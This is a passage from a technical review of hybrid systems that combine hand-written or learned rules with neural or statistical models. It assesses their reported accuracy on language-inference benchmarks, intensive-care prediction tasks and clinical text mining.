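The test data were 4,906 pairs from SICK, a collection of about 10,000 sentence pairs based on picture captions. Many of its labels are doubtful. For example, the original annotators labelled a truck going down a hill and a truck going up a hill as neutral, and later researchers changed the label to contradiction. Adding MonaLog raised BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.0% (about 47 pairs) with partly corrected labels, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.4% with the original labels.

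The rules and sentences were the same both times, so whether the rules raised or lowered the score depended on which labels were used. MonaLog's precision on contradictions was 95.0% with the corrected labels and 80.1% with the original ones. The corrections may also favour rules, because earlier researchers chose many of the pairs to recheck from those a simple rule-based program could solve. A one-point gain under these conditions is weak evidence that the rules helped.

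Hu and colleagues gained more from the rules by also using them to generate training data. MonaLog produced about 42,000 extra labelled pairs, and BERT trained on these reached 86.7% on the corrected labels without rules at the decision stage. This includes a small boost from relabelling BERT's less confident entailments and contradictions as neutral. Putting MonaLog in front of the retrained BERT raised accuracy to 87.5%, so the benefits of the two uses did not completely overlap.

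### Hy-NLI and the dog with a bone

A fallback design always gives the rules priority. In *Hy-NLI*, Kalouli, Crouch and de Paiva (2020) instead trained a gate to decide which component's answer to use. They expected neural models to do better on sentence pairs that depend on word meaning and general knowledge, and a symbolic engine to do better on negation, quantifiers and similar constructions.

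Their example has the premise "The dog is eating a bone" and the hypothesis "The dog is not eating a large bone". The symbolic engine handles it in four steps:

1. It parses both sentences and records who does what to whom separately from whether the event happens. The eating happens in the premise but not in the hypothesis.
2. It matches "dog" with "dog", "eat" with "eat" and "bone" with "bone", and marks each match as equal. With the help of WordNet, it could also have matched "dog" with "animal".
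3. It adjusts the matches for modifiers. A bone is more general than a large bone, so eating a bone is also more general than eating a large bone.
4. It checks what follows. The general event happens, and the hypothesis denies only a more specific one. The dog may be eating a small bone, so the engine returns "neutral".

Most of the engine's rules are hand-written, but an algorithm also mined patterns from the SICK training data, and the researchers checked these and kept more than 20. One pattern treats a pair of sentences as a contradiction if the subject and object are swapped. It works for "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog" but fails for verbs such as "meet", because if a boy met a girl, she also met him.

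The gate is a small neural network. It takes as input only the engine's analysis, such as which matches are equal or more general and which events happen, and not the words themselves. For each training pair, the researchers recorded whether the engine, the neural model or both had found the right label, and the gate learned to predict this. If it predicts that both are right, the system uses the neural model's label.

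The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS has 40,000 pairs that test word order, negation and comparisons with "more" and "less". HANS, the word-overlap test that Clark and colleagues used, has 30,000 pairs. XLNet is another pretrained language model.

| System | SICK, corrected | DAS | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine | 78.5 | 90.8 | 71.7 |
| BERT | 86.5 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| Hybrid with BERT | 84.8 | 90.8 | 68.9 |
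| XLNet | 85.8 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid with XLNet | 83.0 | 72.6 | 53.5 |

Always giving the most common label would score 50% on DAS and HANS, so BERT had learned nothing useful for either. The hybrid with BERT was 40.6 points more accurate than BERT alone on DAS and 21.4 points more accurate on HANS, but 1.7 points less accurate on SICK. The engine alone did as well as the hybrid on DAS and better on HANS, so adding BERT to the engine helped only on SICK.

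The hybrid therefore suits a mixture of ordinary and difficult pairs. On a mixture of SICK and HANS pairs, the hybrid would beat BERT if more than about 7% came from HANS, and the engine alone would beat the hybrid above about 69%. Kalouli and colleagues report an average of 81.5% for the hybrid and 80.3% for the engine, but these averages give two thirds of the weight to datasets they chose because neural models do badly on them.

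### What the gate had seen in training

Kalouli and colleagues trained the gate only on pairs from SICK, and not on any of DAS or HANS. SICK contains some negation but few of the more complex constructions, and they think this shortage explains the gate's mistakes on HANS. Because the gate was not trained on DAS, its success there is evidence that a gate can work on OOD data, at least when its features describe sentence structure instead of vocabulary.

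The results with XLNet are much less encouraging. The engine, the gate's features and the training pairs were the same, and XLNet's accuracy on SICK was within a point of BERT's. Yet the XLNet hybrid was 18.2 points less accurate on DAS than the BERT hybrid, and no more accurate on HANS than XLNet alone. Small differences in which SICK pairs each model got right seem to have changed how the gate handled unfamiliar pairs, which could not be predicted from accuracy on SICK.

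The training procedure may have contributed. The researchers trained the gate on the same SICK pairs as the neural models, which makes the gate overestimate the models' reliability. Pairs that only the engine got right were rare, so to balance the two groups, the researchers had to discard many pairs that only the neural model got right.

The engine had a clearer advantage than the gate. Other researchers had published DAS and HANS before Hy-NLI, and Hy-NLI's designers built the engine for constructions that neural models were known to get wrong. This is a legitimate use of prior knowledge, but the results only show how rules perform on a shift that their designers foresaw. An unexpected shift could be much harder.

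BERT was also a weak baseline on HANS because it was fine-tuned on only 4,439 SICK pairs. Clark and colleagues used the much larger MNLI collection and trained their model not to rely on word overlap. It scored only a point below Hy-NLI on HANS, with no rules at the decision stage. Kalouli and colleagues avoided MNLI because they considered its labels inconsistent. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a better-trained model would need the rule engine.

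Even a perfectly trained gate picks one component for the whole sentence pair, so it can't solve a pair that needs both. *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) uses both components by searching for a chain of small edits from the premise to the hypothesis. If the premise describes a motorcyclist "with a red helmet" riding "down the road", logical rules can delete "with a red helmet", and a neural paraphrase detector can then accept "along a roadway" for "down the road".

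NeuralLog reached 90.3% on SICK, compared with 86.7% for BERT. Its accuracy fell to 71.4% without the paraphrase detector and to 74.7% without the logical rules, so it needed both. Chen and colleagues also list Hy-NLI at 86.5%, but Kalouli and colleagues report that figure for BERT alone and 84.8% for their hybrid. On MED, which tests the word replacements that NeuralLog's rules were written to perform, NeuralLog scored 93.4%, compared with 71.6% for a BERT model with extra training on such inferences.

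### A prover that acts only on "uncertain"

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) uses a simple condition instead of a learned gate to decide when a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, may change a language model's answer. Given several premises, the system must label a hypothesis true, false or, on most of the datasets, uncertain. The prover may change the model's answer only if that answer is "uncertain".

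```
the language model proposes a chain of steps and a verdict
for each step:
    translate the step and its supporting statements into logic
    keep the step only if the prover can prove it
if the verdict is "true" or "false":
    return the verdict
if the premises and kept steps prove the hypothesis:
    return "true"
if they prove its opposite:
    return "false"
return "uncertain"
```

In one problem, Bob is cold and red, and the question is whether he is green. The rules are that cold people are smart, smart people are furry, furry red people are big, big people are kind, and people who are kind and big are not green. The language model Grok 4.3 worked out that Bob is smart, stopped there and answered "uncertain". The prover completed the chain and changed the answer to "false".

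The prover's rules are the laws of logic, which hold whatever the source of the data. The translation into logic is the weak point, because a language model does it.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five language models. The "prover alone" column is closest to a purely symbolic system, because a language model translates the whole problem at once and the prover's result is final.

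| Dataset | Problems | Model's own verdict | Prover alone | Logic-LM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 182 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 210 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 225 | 87.4 | 97.2 | 81.6 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 200 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

Logic-LM, the strongest competitor on FOLIO and ProverQA, is also a hybrid. It translates the whole problem for a solver and falls back on the language model's reasoning if the translation doesn't run. The leads of 5.3 and 4.9 points over Logic-LM therefore reflect the difference between two ways of using a solver. The gain over the language model's own answer, 6.0 points on FOLIO and 13.8 on ProverQA, better measures what the prover adds.

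On ProofWriter, the prover alone was level with the hybrid, since the 0.4-point gap is well within what chance would produce. A program wrote ProofWriter's problems in short, regular sentences that a language model can translate reliably, so the hybrid had nothing left to improve. Human experts wrote FOLIO's problems in more natural language, and there the prover alone did worse than the model's own answers.

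### What the condition contributes

Across all datasets and models, the prover changed 378 answers. It corrected 326, turned 19 right answers into wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 33. In terms of the gain formula, the prover acted on 9.3% of cases and was right on 86% of them, compared with 5% for the model on the same cases.

The model was wrong so often on these cases because its typical mistake was to stop reasoning too early. On ProverQA problems with a definite answer, it answered "uncertain" 47.4% of the time and gave the opposite answer only 1.4% of the time. The steps it did propose were mostly sound, and the prover accepted 93% of them on the three datasets that allow "uncertain".

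Canoğlu and Qara also removed the condition and let the prover overrule the model's definite answers. Of 2,500 such answers, the prover overturned 13, replacing seven correct answers with wrong ones and correcting three wrong ones. Average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.9%. The restriction is sensible, but it seems safe mostly because the prover and the model rarely gave opposite answers. It could matter more with a model that is often confidently wrong, but it would then also prevent more useful corrections.

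Checking the individual steps made more difference. When the prover used every step the model had proposed, including those it could not prove, harmful changes rose from 19 to 89. When it used only the premises, accuracy was 86.9% on FOLIO and 77.0% on ProverQA, so most of the gain came from running the prover on problems the model had left open. Canoğlu and Qara did not test a second language model on those same problems, which would show how much of the gain depends on logic.

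The gain was also much larger for weaker models. On ProverQA, it was 25.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which started at 52.9%, and 4.3 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash, which started at 74.3%. The five models do not include any of the strongest of late 2026, which may give up less often and so leave the prover less to correct.

The system had to solve these problems without seeing the answers, but we can't measure how far they differ from its training data. There is no in-distribution dataset to compare them with, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the models' training text resembled these public benchmarks. The closest thing to a controlled shift is proof length in ProofWriter. On problems with a definite answer, the models gave up on 2% of one-step proofs and about 25% of those with three to five steps. With the prover's help, accuracy was still at least 89% at every length.

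### Proofs from contradictory premises

Some of the 326 corrections were right by chance. In classical logic, contradictory premises prove everything, so a bad translation that makes the premises contradictory can let the prover prove any hypothesis. The prover tries the hypothesis before its negation, so in these cases it always returns "true".

One ProverQA problem has a premise about people who think outside the box or bring joy to adults. In the dataset, this "or" means one or the other but not both, whereas the translation allowed both. This made the premises contradict each other, and the prover changed the answer from "uncertain" to "true" when the right answer was "false".

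Contradictions of this kind caused 41 of the 52 changes that ended in a wrong answer. They also caused 28 of the corrections, which were right only because the answer happened to be "true". Without these changes, there would be 298 corrections and 6 harmful changes. The prover could check for contradictions first and make no change when it finds one. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of correct changes from 78.4% to 96.4%. But overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points because the system would lose its lucky corrections, so a developer who tuned it for benchmark accuracy would leave the fault in place.

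### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Logic can also fail because people leave obvious facts unstated. In one FOLIO problem about restaurant ratings, the prover rejected two of the model's steps because no premise states that Subway is a restaurant.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o's own step-by-step reasoning with a system in which GPT-4o translates the problem into a program and a solver finds the answer. On logic puzzles in which every clue is explicit but the number of possible arrangements is huge, the solver raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model, reached 35.2% with the solver, which was also higher than GPT-4o's accuracy without it.

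On EntailmentBank, where the task is to connect everyday facts to a conclusion, using the solver lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4%. Part of this drop may be due to GPT-4o's prompt, which included a worked example of a good translation for the puzzles but not for EntailmentBank. On the puzzles, the same kind of solver scored 28.9% without an example and 58.8% with one. Still, He and Wang found that the translations left out facts that the original sentences only implied, and a solver cannot detect these omissions.

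## Clinicians reviewing learned rules in intensive care

MonaLog and the engine in Hy-NLI consist mostly of hand-written rules. In intensive care, several research groups have instead used an algorithm to learn rules from patient records, which clinicians review before anyone uses the model. The groups hope clinicians can spot and remove relations that hold only in one hospital's records, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia project.

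### From patient records to reviewed rules

Gennatas and colleagues introduced this method, which they call expert-augmented machine learning, to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They had 24,508 cases from one hospital in Boston, each described by 17 variables such as age, heart rate and blood urea nitrogen. The method has five steps:

1. Gradient boosting trains a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it.
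2. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends becomes a rule, such as "age above 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". This produced about 2,000 rules.
3. LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, selects the rules that help most. It kept 126.
4. Clinicians rate each rule on a five-point scale, judging whether the patients it describes have a higher or lower risk of death than patients in general. They see typical values for both groups but not how many patients died.
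5. The researchers rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate. They then refit the model so that rules with very different ranks have less influence or none.

The first three steps are an existing method called RuleFit. The clinicians' review is new and takes little time. Fifteen clinicians each rated all 126 rules, in 41 minutes on average.

The last step has two versions. The hard version drops every rule whose ranks differ by more than a set amount. The soft version keeps all the rules but adds this penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

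penalty = λ × Σ (1 + γ × |Δ_k| / (s_k + 4 × s_max)) × c_k²

Here c_k is the weight of rule k and Δ_k is the difference between its two ranks. The standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of the rule is s_k, and the largest for any rule is s_max. The setting λ controls how strongly training shrinks all weights, and γ controls the extra shrinkage for disputed rules.

As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.5, s_max is 1, and a rule's ranks are 40 places apart. If the clinicians disagreed about this rule as much as about any other, the penalty on its weight is 1 + 0.5 × 40/5, or five times the ordinary penalty. If they all gave it the same rating, the penalty is six times the ordinary one. Disagreement therefore reduces the amount added to the ordinary penalty by at most a fifth.

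An algorithm learns the rules' conditions, cut-offs and weights from the data, and the clinicians only filter the resulting rules. The finished model is a weighted sum of learned rules, with no separate classifier. Any extra robustness therefore has to come from the clinicians' ability to tell which relations will continue to hold.

### Recoded and later patients

Gennatas and colleagues trained their models on patients from 2001 to 2008. The database's maintainers later rebuilt it, changing the values of some variables for the same patients, and added patients treated between 2008 and 2012. This gave the researchers two tests on shifted data. The recoded records isolate a change in the inputs, because the patients and their outcomes are the same. Some of these patients were in the training data, but that should, if anything, favour the model with the most rules. The later patients are new,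 and the hospital had also changed its records software in 2008.

The researchers removed rules in stages, starting with the most disputed. This lowered the AUC on held-back patients from the original data. On both the recoded and the later patients, removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC, but it fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left. Gennatas and colleagues think the model had become too simple by then, and that it might have done better if the clinicians had rated all 2,000 original rules, which would have left more good ones to choose from.

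The article shows the size of these gains only in graphs, but it reports a significance test for models trained on 6,400 cases. The test compared models trained on ten different subsamples of the data, and the smaller rule set had a higher AUC (p ≈ 0.001). This shows that the gain did not depend on which patients were in the training sample, but it can't show how the gain would vary between hospitals, since every patient came from the same one.

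The filter also seemed to reduce the amount of training data needed. With only the less disputed rules, performance levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. But this reduction applies only to fitting the weights, because the algorithm had already used thousands of patients to find the rules, and the researchers needed those patients' death rates to identify the disputed ones. A small hospital could benefit only if a larger one had already found and filtered the rules. The reduction also disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the rebuilt database.

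The model performed best on held-back patients from the original data when it kept every rule, so a developer with data from only that source would not have chosen the filter. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, with enough data from that source, tuning would set the influence of the clinicians' ratings to zero. They recommend choosing the filter's strength on a separate validation set, ideally from another institution.

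### Why the clinicians and the data disagreed

Some disputes led the researchers to faults in the data. One disputed rule described patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds to speech and other stimuli. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 43 places above its rank by death rate. A very low score normally means someone is gravely ill, but staff can't properly assess a patient who has a breathing tube, and the database gave all such patients the lowest score.

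The score therefore mixed two groups. Of the 1,236 patients with low scores and no breathing tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 with a tube. Because the second group was about five times as large, the model underestimated the danger of a very low coma score. The database's maintainers confirmed the coding, which researchers using these data had mostly overlooked. A model trained on these scores could underestimate the risk to unconscious patients at any hospital that records the scores differently.

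The other fault concerned the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated patients with high values as low risk, but their risk in the data was higher. More than half of patients had no recorded value, and the researchers had filled each gap with the average, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules covered patients with a ratio above 336.67 or 342.31, just beyond that average.

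These cut-offs excluded everyone with a filled-in value. Only about 6% of the patients with missing values had a breathing tube, compared with 60% of those with measured values, so most patients above the cut-off were on a ventilator. Of the patients above 336.67, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The rules were indirectly detecting a breathing tube, which was not among the 17 variables. This shortcut would stop working if another hospital measured the ratio in more of its patients or filled the gaps differently.

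When someone finds such a fault, repairing the data is better than dropping the rule. Recording whether a patient has a breathing tube would fix every rule that uses the coma score, and would help any other kind of model too. The filter removes only the rules that clinicians disputed, so it can leave others that use the same faulty score.

Gennatas and colleagues list the 12 most disputed rules, six in each direction, and trace only three to the coma scores or oxygen values. For another six, the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being very old but otherwise in fair condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin, although earlier studies had linked both to mortality. The last three rules combine low coma scores with lower heart rates, so the miscoded scores may have contributed there too.

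The hard filter discards all 12 rules. Discarding them can still improve the model if the bad rules hurt performance on new data more than the good ones help, but that balance could easily differ in another dataset.

### Removing children's breathing tubes

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tried the method on children in intensive care. Staff may have to put a breathing tube back if they remove it too early, but waiting too long increases the risk of lung injury and pneumonia. Every four hours, the model predicts whether the child will have come off the tube 12 hours later without needing it again within the next 48 hours.

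The data covered 1,436 periods on a breathing tube in two children's units. The researchers trained on the earlier 80% of cases from one unit, then tested on the latest 20% from that unit and on all cases from the other. RuleFit kept 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them in a median of 20 minutes. To score how disputed each rule was, the researchers took the difference between its rank from the clinicians and its rank in the data, then divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A rule therefore counted as more disputed if the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the data.

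The table gives the AUC for each version. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

| Model | Same unit, later patients | Other unit | Difference from RuleFit in other unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, no clinicians | 0.817 | 0.791 | – |
| Soft version | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
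| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

The largest gain in the other unit is 0.007. Out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one time that led to successful removal and one that didn't, the filtered model would put about seven more in the right order. Digitale and colleagues say a difference this small is unlikely to matter clinically.

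The figure is probably also a little too high. The researchers had no third dataset for choosing how many rules to drop, so they reported every version, and the one with three rules dropped counts as the best only because it scored highest on the test sets. Its interval doesn't account for that choice. All seven versions beat RuleFit in the other unit, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which version is chosen. But the seven results are far from independent, because the versions share most of their rules and were all scored on the same 238 children.

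Dropping a single rule produced about four fifths of the best gain. The rule covered children who had been on a breathing tube for only 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average and had not been marked as ineligible for a trial of breathing unaided. In the training data, the tube was never removed successfully in these cases, so the rule ranked last of 46. The clinicians ranked it fourth from the top. In the test data, the success rate for such children was 20% in the first unit and 40% in the second. The clinicians were therefore closer to the truth than the training data, although Digitale and colleagues suspect that the 12-hour figure had confused them.

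A rate of zero that rises to 20% among later patients in the same unit looks like overfitting to a small group, or like a change in practice. In either case, a statistician might have suspected the rule without asking clinicians. A useful control would have been to drop the rules whose success rates varied most between parts of the training data. If that had worked equally well, the clinicians' knowledge would not have been the reason for the gain.

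The filtered models also differ from RuleFit in how their weights were fitted. RuleFit used LASSO, but the researchers refitted the filtered models with ridge regression, which shrinks large weights without setting any to zero. The results include no ridge model that kept all 46 rules with an ordinary penalty, so some of the gain of 0.007 may come from the new regression method.

The two units also belong to the same academic medical centre and use the same records software, and the survey went to clinicians who worked in either unit or both. Some raters therefore knew the patients in the second unit, where the researchers would test the model. Using that knowledge is sensible when adapting a model for a particular hospital, but it makes the result weaker evidence for hospitals that none of the raters know.

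The filter did not help on the later patients from the first unit, even though they differed somewhat from the training patients. Infectious diseases were the main diagnosis in 30.9% of their cases, compared with 12.8% in the training data. Gennatas and colleagues found a gain on later patients, but their test covered four further years and a change of software. Perhaps the filter is worth using only when a shift is fairly large or affects the relations that clinicians distrust.

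The labels pose a further difficulty. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mostly predicts when staff decide to remove the tube, because a child who could have breathed unaided but kept the tube counts as a failure. The survey, however, asked clinicians about the chance of successful removal. If staff usually waited longer to remove the tube, a clinician who correctly judged that a group of children could breathe on their own would disagree with the data, and the filter would count that disagreement as a fault in the rule.

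### A liver study without outside data

In *Predicting post–liver transplant outcomes in patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure* (2023), Ge, Digitale and colleagues used the method to predict deaths after liver transplants. They randomly divided 1,384 patients from three University of California hospitals into training, validation and test sets. Fifteen liver specialists from around the world rated the rules, and the researchers dropped the most disputed quarter.

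For death within a year, the AUC was 0.707 with the filter and 0.719 without it. For death within 90 days, it was 0.678 with the filter and 0.707 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 149 patients died within a year, too few for the study to detect a small effect. The study had no external test set, so these results are not evidence against the filter's usefulness on data from other sources. They are consistent with Gennatas and colleagues' finding that the filter doesn't help on data from the training source.

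Ge and colleagues could have learned more from their data by training on two hospitals and testing on the third, since their records showed which hospital had treated each patient. The smallest hospital had only 173 patients, but the largest had 801.

The biggest disagreements were over measures that specialists use every day, such as age and a standard score for the severity of liver disease. The specialists rated these as more important than they were in the data. The specialists may be biased towards familiar measures, or the measures may be less informative among people who have already received a transplant, since doctors use the severity score to decide who gets one. The rankings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

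### Early warnings from Guangzhou to Boston

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns staff when an intensive care patient's blood pressure or oxygen level may become dangerously low within three hours. The researchers trained it on second-by-second recordings of 1,702 patients in Guangzhou, China, and tested it on 4,177 patients from the Boston hospital that had supplied Gennatas and colleagues' data.

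The clinicians had a larger role than in the other studies. A random forest supplied 3,198 rules, and LASSO reduced them to 389. Three experts scored how well each rule fitted medical knowledge. The researchers then removed rules that had both the lowest expert score and poor accuracy, as well as rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling. This left 180 rules. A panel of 15 experts looked at the patients who had set off each rule and changed some of its conditions, and an algorithm then searched for the best new cut-offs. The finished system has no weights and sounds an alert whenever a patient meets all the conditions of any one rule.

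In Boston, the system reached an F1 of 0.53. The random forest scored 0.46 with its standard threshold and 0.48 with the threshold that gave the best F1 in Guangzhou. This is a clear improvement on an external test set, but it doesn't show how much the experts contributed. The system differs from the forest in the LASSO step, the expert selection, the rewritten conditions and the new cut-offs. Wang and colleagues separate the effects of these changes only partly, and only on the Guangzhou test patients. In that group, LASSO raised the F1 from 0.48 to 0.52, and the expert stage, including the new cut-offs, raised it to 0.56. They don't report a Boston score for the 389 rules before the experts saw them.

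The system's lead over the forest was also about as large in Guangzhou (0.08) as in Boston (0.07, with the standard threshold). It therefore looks like a generally better predictor, like Hybrid B in the earlier invented example, with no special advantage on unfamiliar patients. In the two studies that compared RuleFit with and without the clinicians' filter on shifted data, the filter improved performance only on the shifted data.

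The rules had a higher F1 than the forest with the tuned threshold, but they caught fewer of the 2,529 dangerous episodes in Boston (1,045 compared with 1,109) and gave a shorter median warning (20 minutes compared with 40). More than 70% of the rules' alerts were correct, compared with about 53% of the forest's, a figure inferred from its F1. A ward that already has too many alarms might prefer the rules, which produced about one alert per patient every 20 hours, while a ward that mainly wants time to react might prefer the forest.

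The forest was not the strongest available baseline either, since XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, had a higher AUC in Boston (0.85 against 0.83). Adding laboratory results and demographic data raised XGBoost's AUC to 0.89. The rule system outputs only yes or no, so it has no AUC to compare with these figures.

### When experts fix the structure

Clinicians can also shape a model before training. Samadi, Guzman-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid modeling framework for generalizable and interpretable predictions of ICU mortality*, predicted deaths among ventilated patients with influenza or pneumonia from 12 diagnosis codes, each either present or absent. Medical knowledge determined which codes the model could combine. Its five modules cover kidney failure, infections, liver failure, mental disorders and lung failure. The kidney module, for example, takes only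 two inputs, whether the patient has sepsis and whether they have renal failure. Each module outputs a 0 or a 1, and an output module turns the five values into a prediction.

This structure has far fewer entries to fit in training. A table with an entry for every combination of 12 codes would need 4,096 entries, about three times the number of training patients. The five modules need only 34 entries in total, and the output module needs another 32. However, the model can't represent some interactions. If sepsis were especially dangerous in patients with a lung condition, the model could learn this only through the single digit from each module.

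Training fills in the modules by comparing patients. If two patients have the same codes everywhere except in the kidney module, and one died while the other survived, that is evidence that the kidney module should give different answers for their two combinations of codes. The algorithm counts these conflicting pairs of patients for every two combinations, then divides the combinations into a 0 group and a 1 group to separate as many conflicting pairs as possible. A majority vote among the training patients sets the output module.

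The structure came from both medical knowledge and data. As in the other studies, the experts worked with material that an algorithm had selected. A random forest first identified which diagnosis codes predicted death, and a medical professional then chose and grouped the 12 that the model uses. The researchers left out heart failure because it helped little in their data.

Samadi and colleagues trained the model at one German hospital, tested it at four others, and compared it with XGBoost using the same 12 codes. The scores for the training hospital were measured on the training data.

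| Hospital | Patients | Died | XGBoost accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | XGBoost AUC | Hybrid AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 1,391 | 31.6% | 93.7% | 89.9% | 0.930 | 0.921 |
| Hospital 1 | 254 | 30.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Hospital 2 | 558 | 64.2% | 91.8% | 89.4% | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Hospital 3 | 948 | 23.1% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 0.852 | 0.881 |
| Hospital 4 | 2,171 | 24.7% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 0.864 | 0.892 |

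XGBoost fitted the training data better, but the hybrid's AUC was 0.021 to 0.029 higher at three of the four new hospitals and equal at Hospital 2. These gains are larger than the 0.007 in Digitale and colleagues' study, and they come from separate hospitals instead of two units of one medical centre. One would expect such gains if the expert structure reduced overfitting.

Some of the differences in accuracy represent few patients. The hybrid's lead is about eight patients at Hospital 1 and four at Hospital 3, and XGBoost's lead at Hospital 2 is about 13. The figures for Hospital 4 are also inconsistent. Given the number of deaths there, the recall and precision that Samadi and colleagues report imply accuracies of about 92.9% for the hybrid and 92.3% for XGBoost, a gap of 0.6 points instead of the reported 1.8.

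Samadi and colleagues argue that the hybrid helps most where patients differ from the training patients, because Hospital 2 had the most similar combinations of diagnoses by their measure. Four hospitals are too few to establish this pattern. Hospital 2 was the most unusual in other respects, with twice the training hospital's death rate and liver disease in 55.0% of patients, compared with 20.2%.

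The study also does not show whether the medical grouping matters or whether any equally simple model would have done as well. It has no version with the 12 codes assigned to modules at random, and no logistic regression, which would need only 13 parameters. Comparing against either would have tested the experts' contribution better than comparing against XGBoost, which is much more flexible and had only 1,391 patients to learn from.

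A clinical review might have changed one module of this model. The module associated mental disorders, a category that includes delirium, with a lower risk of death, although most studies find the opposite. One possible reason is that patients must survive long enough to wake up before anyone can diagnose delirium. The model could have used this pattern because its codes included diagnoses from the whole hospital stay. A panel of clinicians would probably have disputed the module, and the hard filter would then have removed it. Removing it would make sense for a model that guides treatment, but could lower accuracy even at new hospitals, where patients must also survive long enough to be diagnosed.

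## Hand-written rules for medical text

Hospitals keep much of their patient information in notes that staff write in their own words. Researchers use software to turn these notes into data, for example to find every patient with pneumonia. In the intensive care studies, clinicians reviewed rules that an algorithm had learned, but for medical text, experts often write the rules themselves as patterns of words. A pattern such as "arrested for DUI" (driving under the influence) takes a minute to write, but it depends on wording and abbreviations that vary between hospitals, and even between types of note at the same hospital.

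### A hybrid that did worse than its rules

Adding a learned combiner to good rules can reduce accuracy. Karystianis, Nevado and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes*, graded patients' symptoms as absent, mild, moderate or severe. They had 325 labelled records for training and 216 for testing, all from the same source.

An expert read 50 of the training records, and the team then wrote about 210 rules, each tied to one level of severity. For example, requiring psychiatric hospitalisation counts as severe, a diagnosis of bulimia as moderate, and poor appetite as mild. If a record matches rules for several levels, it is assigned the most severe of them.

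The team also trained a small neural network on word counts and simple text patterns. Their hybrid was a network with the same layers, but its only input was the number of times each rule from the rule-based system had fired. It combined the rules using learned weights instead of the experts' order of precedence.

| System | Training records | Test records | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 89.9 | 80.1 | 9.8 |
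| Neural network | 93.0 | 73.4 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid | 89.3 | 72.1 | 17.2 |

The scores are out of 100, give partial credit for near misses, and weight the four levels equally. Only these overall scores are usable, because the article's tables give conflicting counts of the test records at each level.

The rules beat the hybrid by 8 points on the test records, and the combiner is the only major difference between them. Suppose a record mentions one hospitalisation and six mild symptoms. The experts' order makes it severe, but the network has to learn from 325 examples how much the hospitalisation should outweigh the symptoms. The network also had more than 20,000 weights to fit, although a penalty pushed many of them towards zero. A simpler learned combiner might have lost by less, so the result isn't evidence against all learned combiners.

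Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the training records and tests on the rest, gave the team no sign of severe overfitting. The team may have adjusted the network to do well in cross-validation, or the test records may have differed in some way. The labels were also noisy, since the two psychiatrists who graded the records disagreed on about 40% of them and a third psychiatrist had to decide.

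The rules also lost almost 10 points. They gave 74 test records the wrong level, 50 too low and 24 too high. Almost a third of the low errors came from expressions the team had not seen in training, such as "residential treatment". In about a quarter of the high errors, the rules missed a negation, as in "no h/o detox" (no history of detoxification). Reading more than 50 records would probably have prevented some of these errors.

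### Using rules as features or applying them first

A designer can combine hand-written rules with a learned classifier by giving the classifier the rules' outputs as extra features, or by letting the rules decide first. D'Souza and Ng (2014) compared the two approaches in *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes*. Their task was to identify which of 12 time relations holds between two events in a hospital discharge summary. In "She was discharged to rehab", for example, the discharge marks the beginning of rehab.

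The rules were written from intuition and refined on 190 training summaries. One kind of rule uses a program that identifies who did what to whom. If the program marks "rehab" as the destination of "discharged", the rule labels the discharge as the start of the rehab. The rules are sorted by accuracy on the training summaries, and a new case gets its answer from the first rule that applies.

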